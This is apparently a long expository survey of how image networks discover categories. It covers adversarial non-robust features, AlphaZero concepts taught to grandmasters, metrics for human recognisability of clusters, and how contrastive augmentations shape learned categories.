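|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | task discovery | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs), blond or not | untrained network | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, all classes | untrained network | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The networks trained on only half of the usual images, so even the random split on CIFAR-10 gives an accuracy below the usual 0.9 or so. On ImageNet, labels from an untrained network were enough to halve the accuracy.

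The networks still partly followed the human task. A CIFAR-10 network that always followed the hint would have scored zero, so a score of 0.41 means that it also used the objects. On CelebA, which has only two possible answers, an accuracy of 0.42 means that the network matched the untrained network's labels on the other 58% of the images, only a modest majority.

To test what determines which task networks learn, Atanov and colleagues took ten discovered and four human-labelled tasks and made an adversarial split for every pair. When one task had a clearly higher agreement score, the networks learned that one. When the scores were close, accuracy was near 50% for both tasks, but the networks still mostly agreed with each other, so they had learned some third rule. This is a correlation, and its cause is unknown, though a preference for simple rules is one possible explanation. It suggests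 that networks learn a human-labelled task when it has the higher score, and that being human-labelled doesn't itself help.

These splits don't show that networks trained in the ordinary way sort CIFAR-10 by colour. In a random split, many animals are bluish and many vehicles are orange, so a network that relied on colour would misclassify many of its training images. The danger comes from datasets in which two tasks coincide unnoticed, like "animal" and "on grass" in pictures A to D.

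### Cues that people cannot see

Three years before task discovery, researchers at MIT found that a network can learn a human task from cues that people can't see. They were studying adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice that make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter patterns that predict the label, though many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

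They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

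A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It helps on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse what it indicates.

To test whether such features are enough for generalisation, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the labels in the new training set would look unrelated to the pictures, with a dog labelled "ship" and a cat labelled "truck". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with the correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

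In a stricter second version, every class had one fixed wrong label, so that all the dogs, say, became "frogs". A network that learned from the visible content would call the dogs in the test set frogs and get almost everything wrong. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so they had learned a good deal from the invisible cues even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

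The categories in this experiment are ordinary human ones, and only the cues are strange. So even when a network's answers match human labels, it may not be sorting images the way a person would. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that training must build in human priors if we want networks that are both robust and interpretable. Atanov and colleagues later said something similar about finding human tasks.

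Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples contain nothing to learn. He altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. Only 0.8% of these alterations also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, accuracy on normal images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard alterations of the same type. He also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset has features that satisfy it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that other networks should learn nothing from alterations that fool only one. This distinction is reassuring for task discovery, because the agreement score filters out the quirks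 of single networks, though not strange cues that all the networks share.

Later work supports both sides. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original training result, then compared standard alterations with ones designed to fool a single network. After random cropping, rotation or recolouring, images with standard alterations kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while the others returned to their original label about 86% of the time. The weakest attacks relied heavily on quirks of a single network, and stronger ones mostly changed predictive patterns in the data.

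The cues may also be more familiar than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network is using part of a human concept, and that part is easy to disturb because it is small.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the cues remain useful without labels. They trained networks on the altered CIFAR-10 images using ordinary supervised learning and three self-supervised methods, and compared the results with training on normal images. With the worst of the four methods, the networks kept only 31% of their normal accuracy, compared with 79% for images made to carry only robust features. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that belong to one way of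 training. They define a "truly useful" feature as one that works for all four methods. That definition is open to dispute, because a cue that works for a single method still affects every network trained by it. But the result means that the training objective partly determines how strange a network's learned features are.

Such cues can help or hurt a network in practice. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Training that discourages these features lowered accuracy on normal tissue images from 89% to 76%, but raised it from 25% to 46% on tissue images degraded by blur, noise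 and similar defects.

Invisible cues may also mislead networks on unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary network with a robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the robust network was right on 4.3% of them, and only the ordinary network was right on 10%. When the researchers removed fine detail from the first group of images, the ordinary network classified 32% of them correctly. They take this as evidence that the detail had been misleading it. However, they had selected these images because the ordinary network got them wrong, so any change could only improve its score.

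### Unfamiliar is not the same as unlearnable

All this shows that networks use patterns that people don't normally use, but people might still be able to learn them. People have to learn a chess opening or a bird species before they can recognise it, and a discovered task might be unfamiliar in the same way.

The best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Much of what it learned is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the numbers inside the network, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

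They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's representation. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves, so they compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the representations of the position after t moves along a good and a bad continuation, they looked for the v with the smallest total size of entries that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

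Such a v measures something that is more present throughout the good plan than the bad one. No human label enters the calculation.

This produced many candidates, which they filtered twice. First, a concept had to be teachable to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, a concept had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

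Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through three phases. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

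| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the concepts and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop, whereas AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, which later allowed it to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterwards.

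The evidence is encouraging but thin. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder test gives weaker support. If improvement and decline were equally likely, ten changes would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. They acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. They did not run that comparison for the grandmasters, though they did for the student network, which learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

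If the gains are real, the grandmasters seem to have learned from examples something that even the researchers struggled to put into words. The green pixel task is the opposite case, because its rule fits in a sentence but people probably couldn't work it out from examples.

We shouldn't assume the same of image tasks in general. The grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, every plan consisted of moves they already understood, and the filters had removed nearly all the concepts before the grandmasters saw any. Someone who can't see a cue won't learn it from more examples. Most of the tasks that Atanov and colleagues found probably fall between an unfamiliar chess plan and a single green pixel in how easily people could learn to recognise them, but the researchers judged the tasks by eye and didn't try to teach them to anyone.

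## How can we measure whether people recognise a discovered category?

Researchers use four methods to test whether a discovered category makes sense to people. They compare it with existing labels, teach it to people from examples, describe it in words, or compare it statistically with concepts people already have. A category can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Matching to existing labels

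The easiest test to run needs only a dataset that people have already labelled. It is still standard for image clustering, and the benchmark *VLM4Cluster* (2026) uses two of the three scores below.

- Purity is the fraction of images that belong to the most common class in their group.
- Clustering accuracy is the fraction of images whose class matches their group under the best one-to-one pairing of groups with classes. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying them all, which helps because ten groups and ten classes already allow 3,628,800 pairings.
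- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of images that both the grouping and the labels put together, and corrects for luck.

The formula for the last score is

ARI = (b − e) / (m − e)

Here b is the number of pairs that both the grouping and the labels put together, e is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and m is the average of the number of pairs the grouping puts together and the number the labels put together. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

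We can score the division of the six earlier pictures, A to F, into orange and white against the human labels "animal" and "vehicle". The orange group holds one animal and two vehicles, and the white group holds two animals and one vehicle, so purity and clustering accuracy are both 4/6. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 share a label and 6 share a colour. By chance, we would expect 6 × 6/15 = 2.4 pairs to share both, but only 2 do, so the ARI is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4) = −0.11.

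| Grouping of the six pictures | Purity | Clustering accuracy | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, vehicles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange, white | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Coin toss | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Vehicles, animals on grass, animals on a road | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Every picture in its own group | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

Purity alone is a poor score because splitting the data finely enough makes it perfect. More seriously, colour gets exactly the same scores as the coin toss, so the test can't tell an obvious category from noise if the labels leave it out. The same happens with large datasets. For two groups, clustering accuracy is also the similarity measure that Atanov and colleagues used, so the same limitation applies to their finding that most human-labelled tasks had no close counterpart among the discovered ones.

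Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) found real cases of this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They examined clusters of ImageNet photographs from two self-supervised methods. SeLa learns a representation and 3,000 clusters at the same time. MoCo, a contrastive method, learns only a representation, so they ran k-means on it to get 3,000 clusters. One SeLa cluster consists of babies. ImageNet has no label for babies, and the most common label in the cluster is "bassinet". ImageNet labels dogs by breed, but both methods tended to group them by fur, surroundings or activity.

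SeLa and MoCo partly share these departures from the labels. Their clusters had an ARI of 0.093 with each other, while SeLa's had an ARI of 0.083 with the ImageNet labels and MoCo's had 0.053. But the differences are small, and when the researchers made only 1,000 MoCo clusters, SeLa's clusters were closer by ARI to the labels than to MoCo's.

A good match can be a coincidence, especially when there are many candidates. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied this for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them at or near zero for any one image. Each number is called a feature, and the images that activate it form a category. For each attribute that people had labelled, the researchers found the feature, or small set of features, that matched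 it best. To correct for chance matches, they then subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

They also made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matched features switched on and off with that attribute. Larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to do worse on these pairs, so some of their extra matches were probably accidental. The pair test makes matching more trustworthy, but it can't help with a category like the babies, because a feature without a corresponding label is never selected.

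### Learning a category from examples

Laina and colleagues tested whether people could learn the clusters. Each participant saw ten images drawn at random from a cluster and two new ones, one from the cluster and one from outside it, and chose the new image that fitted the ten better. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Participants didn't have to name or describe the cluster. The outside image came either from the rest of the dataset or from the cluster whose average representation was closest to that of the first.

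They sorted the clusters by a stricter version of purity than the one above:

purity = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster, which is larger the more evenly the images are spread over different labels, and K is the number of labels, 1,000. A cluster whose images all have the same label scores 1. An even mix of about 32 labels scores 0.5, and an even mix of about 90 scores 0.35. They took ten clusters per method from each band of purity and asked 20 questions about each cluster. Three people answered each question, so each percentage below is based on 600 answers.

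| Purity | SeLa, random alternative | SeLa, similar alternative | MoCo, random alternative | MoCo, similar alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

People did almost as well on most of these clusters as on 20 ImageNet classes, where they scored 99.0%, when the alternatives were random. They scored about 97% even on clusters as mixed as a set with 16 to 32 equally common labels. They had real trouble only with the least pure clusters, many of which consist of blurry or grainy photographs.

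People found the task much harder when the alternatives were similar. Suppose a person knows the answer with probability p and otherwise guesses between the two options. The expected score is then p + (1 − p)/2. Under this assumption, a score of 55.3% means people knew about one answer in ten, and even the 74.8% for the purest MoCo clusters means they knew only about half.

This implies that people had learned roughly what a cluster contains but not what distinguishes it from similar clusters. If all ten examples show dogs on grass, noticing the dogs is enough to reject most random photographs, but not to reject a dog from a similar cluster. Laina and colleagues also point out that 3,000 clusters are probably too many for photographs with 1,000 labels, so the most similar cluster often shows nearly the same thing. Two clusters of snow leopards, one of portraits and one of full-body views,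 each make sense, but so would a single cluster combining them. A low score against similar alternatives can therefore mean that the algorithm split a sensible category in two, which is a much milder fault than producing an incoherent one.

Laina and colleagues tested ImageNet classes only against random alternatives, so it's unclear how much of the fall with similar alternatives is specific to the discovered clusters. Many people would also confuse two breeds of terrier, so it would help to test ImageNet classes against similar alternatives too.

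For the tasks that Atanov and colleagues discovered, the harder version would be more informative. A two-way task assigns every image to one of two classes, so someone who has understood only the clearest cases will be guessing about images near the boundary. But ten examples may be too few for a subtle category. The chess grandmasters got better at applying AlphaZero's concepts after studying its moves, so failing a quick test doesn't prove that a category can't be learned.

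### Conveying a category in words

Laina and colleagues tested whether words are enough by replacing the ten examples with a short description. People wrote one set of descriptions and a program produced another. The program captioned every photograph separately, then chose for each cluster the caption closest in meaning to the cluster's other captions and furthest from those of other clusters. Participants could answer only one question a day about each cluster, so that they wouldn't learn the cluster from the questions.

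| Purity | SeLa, human description | SeLa, automatic | MoCo, human description | MoCo, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 84.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

Descriptions usually worked slightly less well than examples, but for the least pure SeLa clusters they worked better, at 84.2% against 71.8%. A phrase like "low quality photo" points out something that people may overlook when they look for a common subject in ten pictures. For the ImageNet classes, the class name gave 95.6%, compared with 99.0% from examples. A few of the errors may have come from misleading names, such as "admiral", which in ImageNet is a butterfly.

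The automatic descriptions look better in this test than they are. The program gave the caption "biological species perched on a branch" to 36 different MoCo clusters and 27 SeLa clusters. This caption rules out most random photographs, but nobody could use it to tell the 36 MoCo clusters apart. The program also described materials and shapes badly, because its captioning model had learned mostly to name objects. It called a cluster of felt-like surfaces a tennis ball and a cluster of black circles a cup of coffee.

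### Names from vision-language models

Newer systems use vision-language models, which take images as well as text and reply in text. The system by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, produces names along with its groups, such as "surfing" and "skateboarding" in a grouping by activity. Every category has a description because the system works from text, whereas a category found inside a network has to be named afterwards. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a model whose features respond to both words and images, so each feature can be named after whichever of 98,619 vocabulary words activate it most.

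In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to name the features of their own image encoders. In the usual method, the model looks at the five images that activate a feature most and describes what they share. In the new method, the researchers give the model a blank white image, add the feature directly to the encoder's internal numbers, and have the model describe what the image seems to show. They also tried combining the two methods.

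With thousands of features to name, they checked the names by machine:

- A segmentation model, which outlines whatever part of an image a phrase refers to, marks the named thing in the feature's top images. The score is the overlap with the region where the feature is active.
- CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores how well the name fits those active regions.
- An image generator draws pictures from the name. The researchers measure how strongly the feature responds to them, and how often it responds more strongly than to a random photograph.

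Chance on that last comparison is 50%. Names for the features of Google's Gemma 3 scored 79% when they came from top images with the active regions highlighted, 68% when they came from the blank image, and 84% when they came from both.

Top images could mislead the model about what a feature represents. One feature seems to respond to branches with berries, but the model named it "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", because birds tend to sit on such branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where the two methods' overlap scores differed most. When the model saw highlighted top images, it named an animal instead of the background in 125 cases. When the researchers covered everything except the active region, the model made this mistake in only about 20. These features are not a typical sample, but people who name a category from its top images could easily make the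 same mistake.

### Why typical images flatter a category

Many studies still judge categories by their best examples. For instance, in a user study in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 people looked at the three images that most activated a feature and judged whether the feature showed a valid part of a larger concept.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a feature that is active on pets to show why a name shouldn't be judged only on the images that activate the feature. Suppose there are six photographs, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate the feature, and "animal" fits all three as well as "pet" does. The other three photographs show that "animal" is too broad, because they are of animals but don't activate the feature. A fairer score divides the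 number of images that both fit the name and activate the feature by the number that do either. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

They then tested 18 ways of scoring a name. They randomly deleted half of the labels for the correct concept, or added extra ones, and checked whether the score dropped as it should. Only five measures passed both checks, including the one just described and the ordinary correlation between the concept and the feature's activity over all images. Comparisons like the one Ferrando and colleagues made with generated pictures failed. A name that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a pet feature, could pass such a comparison because drawings of dogs activate the feature well.

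Scores are much lower when people judge names on the full range of images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers which photographs showed the named concept, including photographs that barely activated the neuron. Labelling enough randomly chosen images would have cost about $108,000, but they spent $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the answers statistically. They tested five naming methods on 200 neurons from two networks, and the average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect.

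The two methods that relied on large language models scored at the lower end. The best was a simpler method that picks a concept from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activity. Poor names explain only part of the shortfall, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things that no short name could cover, and the crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, judge a feature's name by how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity. The model first reads captions of small patches from five top images, along with the feature's activity on each patch, and proposes a name. It then uses that name to predict the activity on patches from five other top images and five random images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.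 Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

Sixteen volunteers did a similar exercise on two features, as a check of the method against people. Over 14 images, their scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The mix of top and random images is also one of the sampling schemes that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. The usual automatic measures of interpretability, such as how similar a feature's top images are to each other, did not correlate with the model's scores, and mostly did not correlate with one another in the expected way. A high value on one of these measures is therefore poor evidence that people would understand the feature.

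### Predicting a cluster from many concepts at once

The category of babies failed the matching test because nobody had labelled babies. One remedy is to use far more labels. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) collected labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and more. No dataset has all of these, so they used existing classifiers to add them to the ImageNet photographs.

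An ordinary linear probe predicts one concept from the representation. Reverse probing goes in the opposite direction and predicts the representation from the concepts. The researchers first quantise the representation, which here means running k-means and keeping only the number of the cluster that each image falls into. A linear classifier then tries to predict the cluster from the image's concept labels. The result is the mutual information between the two:

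I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

The first term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before we know anything about the image, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know its concepts. With 1,000 equally large clusters, the initial uncertainty is about 10 bits. If the concepts narrow the choice to eight equally likely clusters, 3 bits remain, so the concepts account for about 7 bits. The researchers estimate the second term from the classifier's errors on images it was not trained on.

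Reverse probing tests combinations of concepts because its classifier receives all the labels together. Suppose a representation puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles at the four corners of a sheet of paper, with the two red groups diagonally opposite. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for "red" fails, although all four clusters are easy to name. The reverse classifier can give the red-square cluster one point for "red" and one for "square", and only a red square gets both. Reverse probing can therefore find the network's category for red squares even though the network has no general category for red.

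Similarly, two clusters of photographs from a later version of MoCo both consisted of French horns and could not be distinguished by their ImageNet labels. When labels for other objects were added, the label "person" distinguished them.

The original MoCo scored 56 out of a maximum of 100, and a network of the same design trained on the ImageNet labels scored 83. Methods with more accurate linear probes mostly scored higher, but not always, so a representation can be slightly more useful for classification and slightly less aligned with the listed concepts.

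Reverse probing is practical for comparing dozens of networks, but it involves no human participants. A low score may only mean that the list lacks the right concept. People may also not recognise clusters that score highly, because the classifier can combine small contributions from hundreds of concepts, which nobody could do by eye.

### Comparing how people and networks judge similarity

The concepts on such a list come from dataset designers, who may have left out distinctions that people rely on. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) instead inferred people's concepts from 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. The pictures covered 1,854 kinds of object. To get comparable answers from VGG-16, an image classifier, they found the two images in each set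 of three with the most similar representations and counted the remaining one as the odd one out.

They then looked for a small number of dimensions that could predict each set of answers. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores are close to zero. Two objects count as similar if they score high on the same dimensions. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network judged whether it was mainly about meaning, such as "food-related", or appearance, such as "round" or "green". Most of the human dimensions were about meaning. Far more of the network's dimensions were about appearance or a mixture of the two, and the same was true of four other networks.

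Similarities between pairs of objects, calculated from the two sets of dimensions, had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80, but one such pair again showed the problem with typical images. Both people and the network had a dimension that seemed to be about animals, with similar pictures at the top. Further down, the human dimension still gave high scores to animals, whereas the network's gave very low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and mesh. Standard ways of visualising the network's dimensions had all supported the obvious names. Only comparing them with the human dimensions over the whole range of images showed where those names didn't fit.

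VGG-16 learned from ImageNet's human labels, so training without labels did not cause these differences. The test also measures only which similarities people use when nobody tells them what to look for. Most people would rarely group objects by roundness unprompted, but they could learn to do it from a few examples.

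## How do the pretraining objective and the training data shape what is found?

The tasks a search finds depend on what the encoder learned before the search began. When Atanov and colleagues replaced the encoder's raw-pixel input with representations from a contrastive network, the tasks seemed to shift from colour towards objects. For example, one side of a new task shows vehicles against many different backgrounds.

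The contrastive method was SimCLR, which makes two copies of each photograph by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and trains the network to pick out each copy's partner from the rest of the batch. Atanov and colleagues trained a small two-layer encoder on the representations from a SimCLR network, but computed the agreement score with fresh networks that learned from raw pixels. SimCLR therefore influenced which tasks the search could propose, but not the test those tasks had to pass.

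To test whether the new search recovered more human-labelled tasks, the EPFL researchers had to find the discovered task closest to each human one. They couldn't list all the discovered tasks, because every flat boundary in the space gives one. Instead they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's representations to predict the human labels, and counted how many images its boundary labelled correctly. They describe the improvement as notable but show it only as smoothed curves. With 128 numbers in the representation, the plot for the original search covers similarities up to about 0.75, and the plot that adds the SimCLR version extends to about 0.85. The best matches may therefore have improved by about ten percentage points, but this is an estimate from the axes, and the researchers don't report a figure.

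A match of 0.85 would still put about one image in seven on the wrong side. That match is surprisingly low, because linear classifiers can do much better on SimCLR representations. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) trained a SimCLR network on CIFAR-10, and a linear classifier on its representations sorted the images into all ten classes with 93.9% accuracy. If the network at EPFL was similar, the human classes were available to the small encoder, and the search for many different high-scoring tasks made the match to some of them less exact.

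Atanov and colleagues attribute the shift away from colour to SimCLR's random recolouring, since a network that must match a photograph with a recoloured copy can't rely on colour. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recolouring, because the SimCLR network also learned to ignore cropping and blur and had a different architecture from the original encoder. A search with a SimCLR network trained without recolouring would have been a better test. The researchers judged both the old and new tasks by eye, so the evidence that people would find the new ones easier to learn is informal.

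### How matching copies produces categories

It isn't obvious why a network that only learns to match copies of single photographs should group different photographs together. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, explain it with a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Every altered copy of every possible photograph is a point. A line joins two points if a single photograph could produce both, and the weight of the line is the probability of drawing that pair:

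w(x, x′) = E[ A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄) ]

Here x̄ is a random original photograph, A(x | x̄) is the probability that altering it gives the copy x, and E is the average over original photographs. Later work calls this the positive-pair graph, because two copies of the same original are called a positive pair.

A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have practically no connection, since no photograph could produce both. Two very different French bulldogs may not be directly connected either, but a chain of other bulldogs, each similar to the next, can link them. Categories that people recognise can therefore form clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few leading out.

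Spectral clustering is a classic method for finding such clusters. It gives each point a short list of numbers, chosen so that strongly connected points get similar numbers while the numbers still vary across the graph. HaoChen and colleagues proved that a network reaches an equivalent result by minimising

L(f) = −2 · E[ f(x) · f(x⁺) ] + E[ ( f(x) · f(x⁻) )² ]

where f(x) is the representation of a copy x, x⁺ is another copy of the same photograph, and x⁻ is a copy of a randomly chosen photograph. The dot between two representations means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. The first term rewards similar representations for partners, and the second penalises large products, positive or negative, between random pairs. "Equivalent" means that any linear classifier that works on one representation has a counterpart with the same predictions on the other. The training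 never builds the graph, which would be far too large, but only samples pairs from it. This loss is a variant of SimCLR's, and it performed about as well in their experiments.

### Red and blue cars, red and blue birds

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of red cars, blue cars, red birds and blue birds, and the network has to match cropped copies of the same photograph. Cropping doesn't turn a car into a bird or red into blue, so the graph has four separate clusters. There are seven ways to sort four clusters into two groups, and all seven keep every photograph's copies together. One way separates cars from birds, but another puts red cars with blue birds and blue cars with red birds, groups that no one would think of as categories.

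If recolouring is added, a copy of a red car may be blue. Lines then join the red cars to the blue cars and the red birds to the blue birds. This leaves two clusters, cars and birds, and only one way to separate them.

The loss shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the network gives every copy two numbers. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on which side of a division the copy is on. The dot product of two copies is then 2 if they are on the same side and 0 if they are on opposite sides. If the two sides are equally large, the second term of the loss is 2 and the loss is 2 − 4s, where s is the probability that two copies of one photograph land on the same side. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of switching colour. The probability that both copies keep their colour is 0.9 × 0.9, and the probability that both switch is 0.1 × 0.1, so their colours match 82% of the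 time.

| Division | Loss without recolouring | Loss with a 10% chance of switching | Loss with a 50% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars against birds | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Red against blue | −2 | −1.28 | 0 |
| Red cars and blue birds against the rest | −2 | −1.28 | 0 |

Lower values are better. Without recolouring, the three divisions tie, so if a network has room for only one, the objective does not favour the one people would choose. Even occasional recolouring breaks the tie in favour of the division into cars and birds. With more numbers available, the network could also record colour, as long as the colour of a copy still helps predict the colour of its partner.

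HaoChen and colleagues also proved a general guarantee. If the representation has k numbers, and k is at least twice the number of classes, the best linear classifier makes an error of at most roughly

α / ρ²

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. α is the error rate of the best possible guess at the original photograph's label from one altered copy. ρ measures what share of the connections one must cut to break the graph into k/2 pieces, so it is large when the graph has few natural breaks left. When every copy has an even chance of switching colour, α is 0 for the label "car" and one half for the label "red". The theorem then promises success on cars and nothing useful on red.

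The theorem covers any labels that the alterations leave unchanged, and it makes no reference to people. But people choose the alterations, and they are good at choosing ones that preserve the labels they care about. For example, Atanov and colleagues advise against training the network to ignore rotation if the aim is to find tasks that depend on the viewpoint.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that are hard to check. It concerns the graph of all possible photographs. In a real dataset, two photographs almost never share an identical copy, so the dataset's own graph would have almost no edges. A trained network approximates the full graph only by treating similar images alike. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) adds that a network of limited capacity recovers only the clusters it can represent.

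There must also be few connections between classes. HaoChen and colleagues argue that this usually holds, since an altered husky will almost never look identical to an altered Birman cat. But cropping can remove the animal. In the six pictures at the start, small crops of the orange cat on grass and the orange tractor on grass might both show only grass. If that happened often, the graph would have more connections between pictures with grass, and animals would be less separated from vehicles. Alterations can therefore create a category that nobody intended, as well as remove one.

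### When one cue crowds out another

Two crops of a photograph usually share both a range of colours and an object, and either may be enough to match them. Chen and colleagues found that when there are two such cues, a network trained contrastively can learn one and ignore the other. They call this feature suppression and demonstrated it with images in which they controlled both cues.

In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. The researchers tested how well a linear classifier could identify digits of each size from the representations of a network trained with SimCLR and of one trained with labels.

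| Width of second digit | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, SimCLR | Second digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so the network learned almost nothing about the small digit from contrastive training next to a large one. The small digit had not changed, and a person could easily read it. Changing the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The best accuracy with an 80-pixel neighbour was 39.9%.

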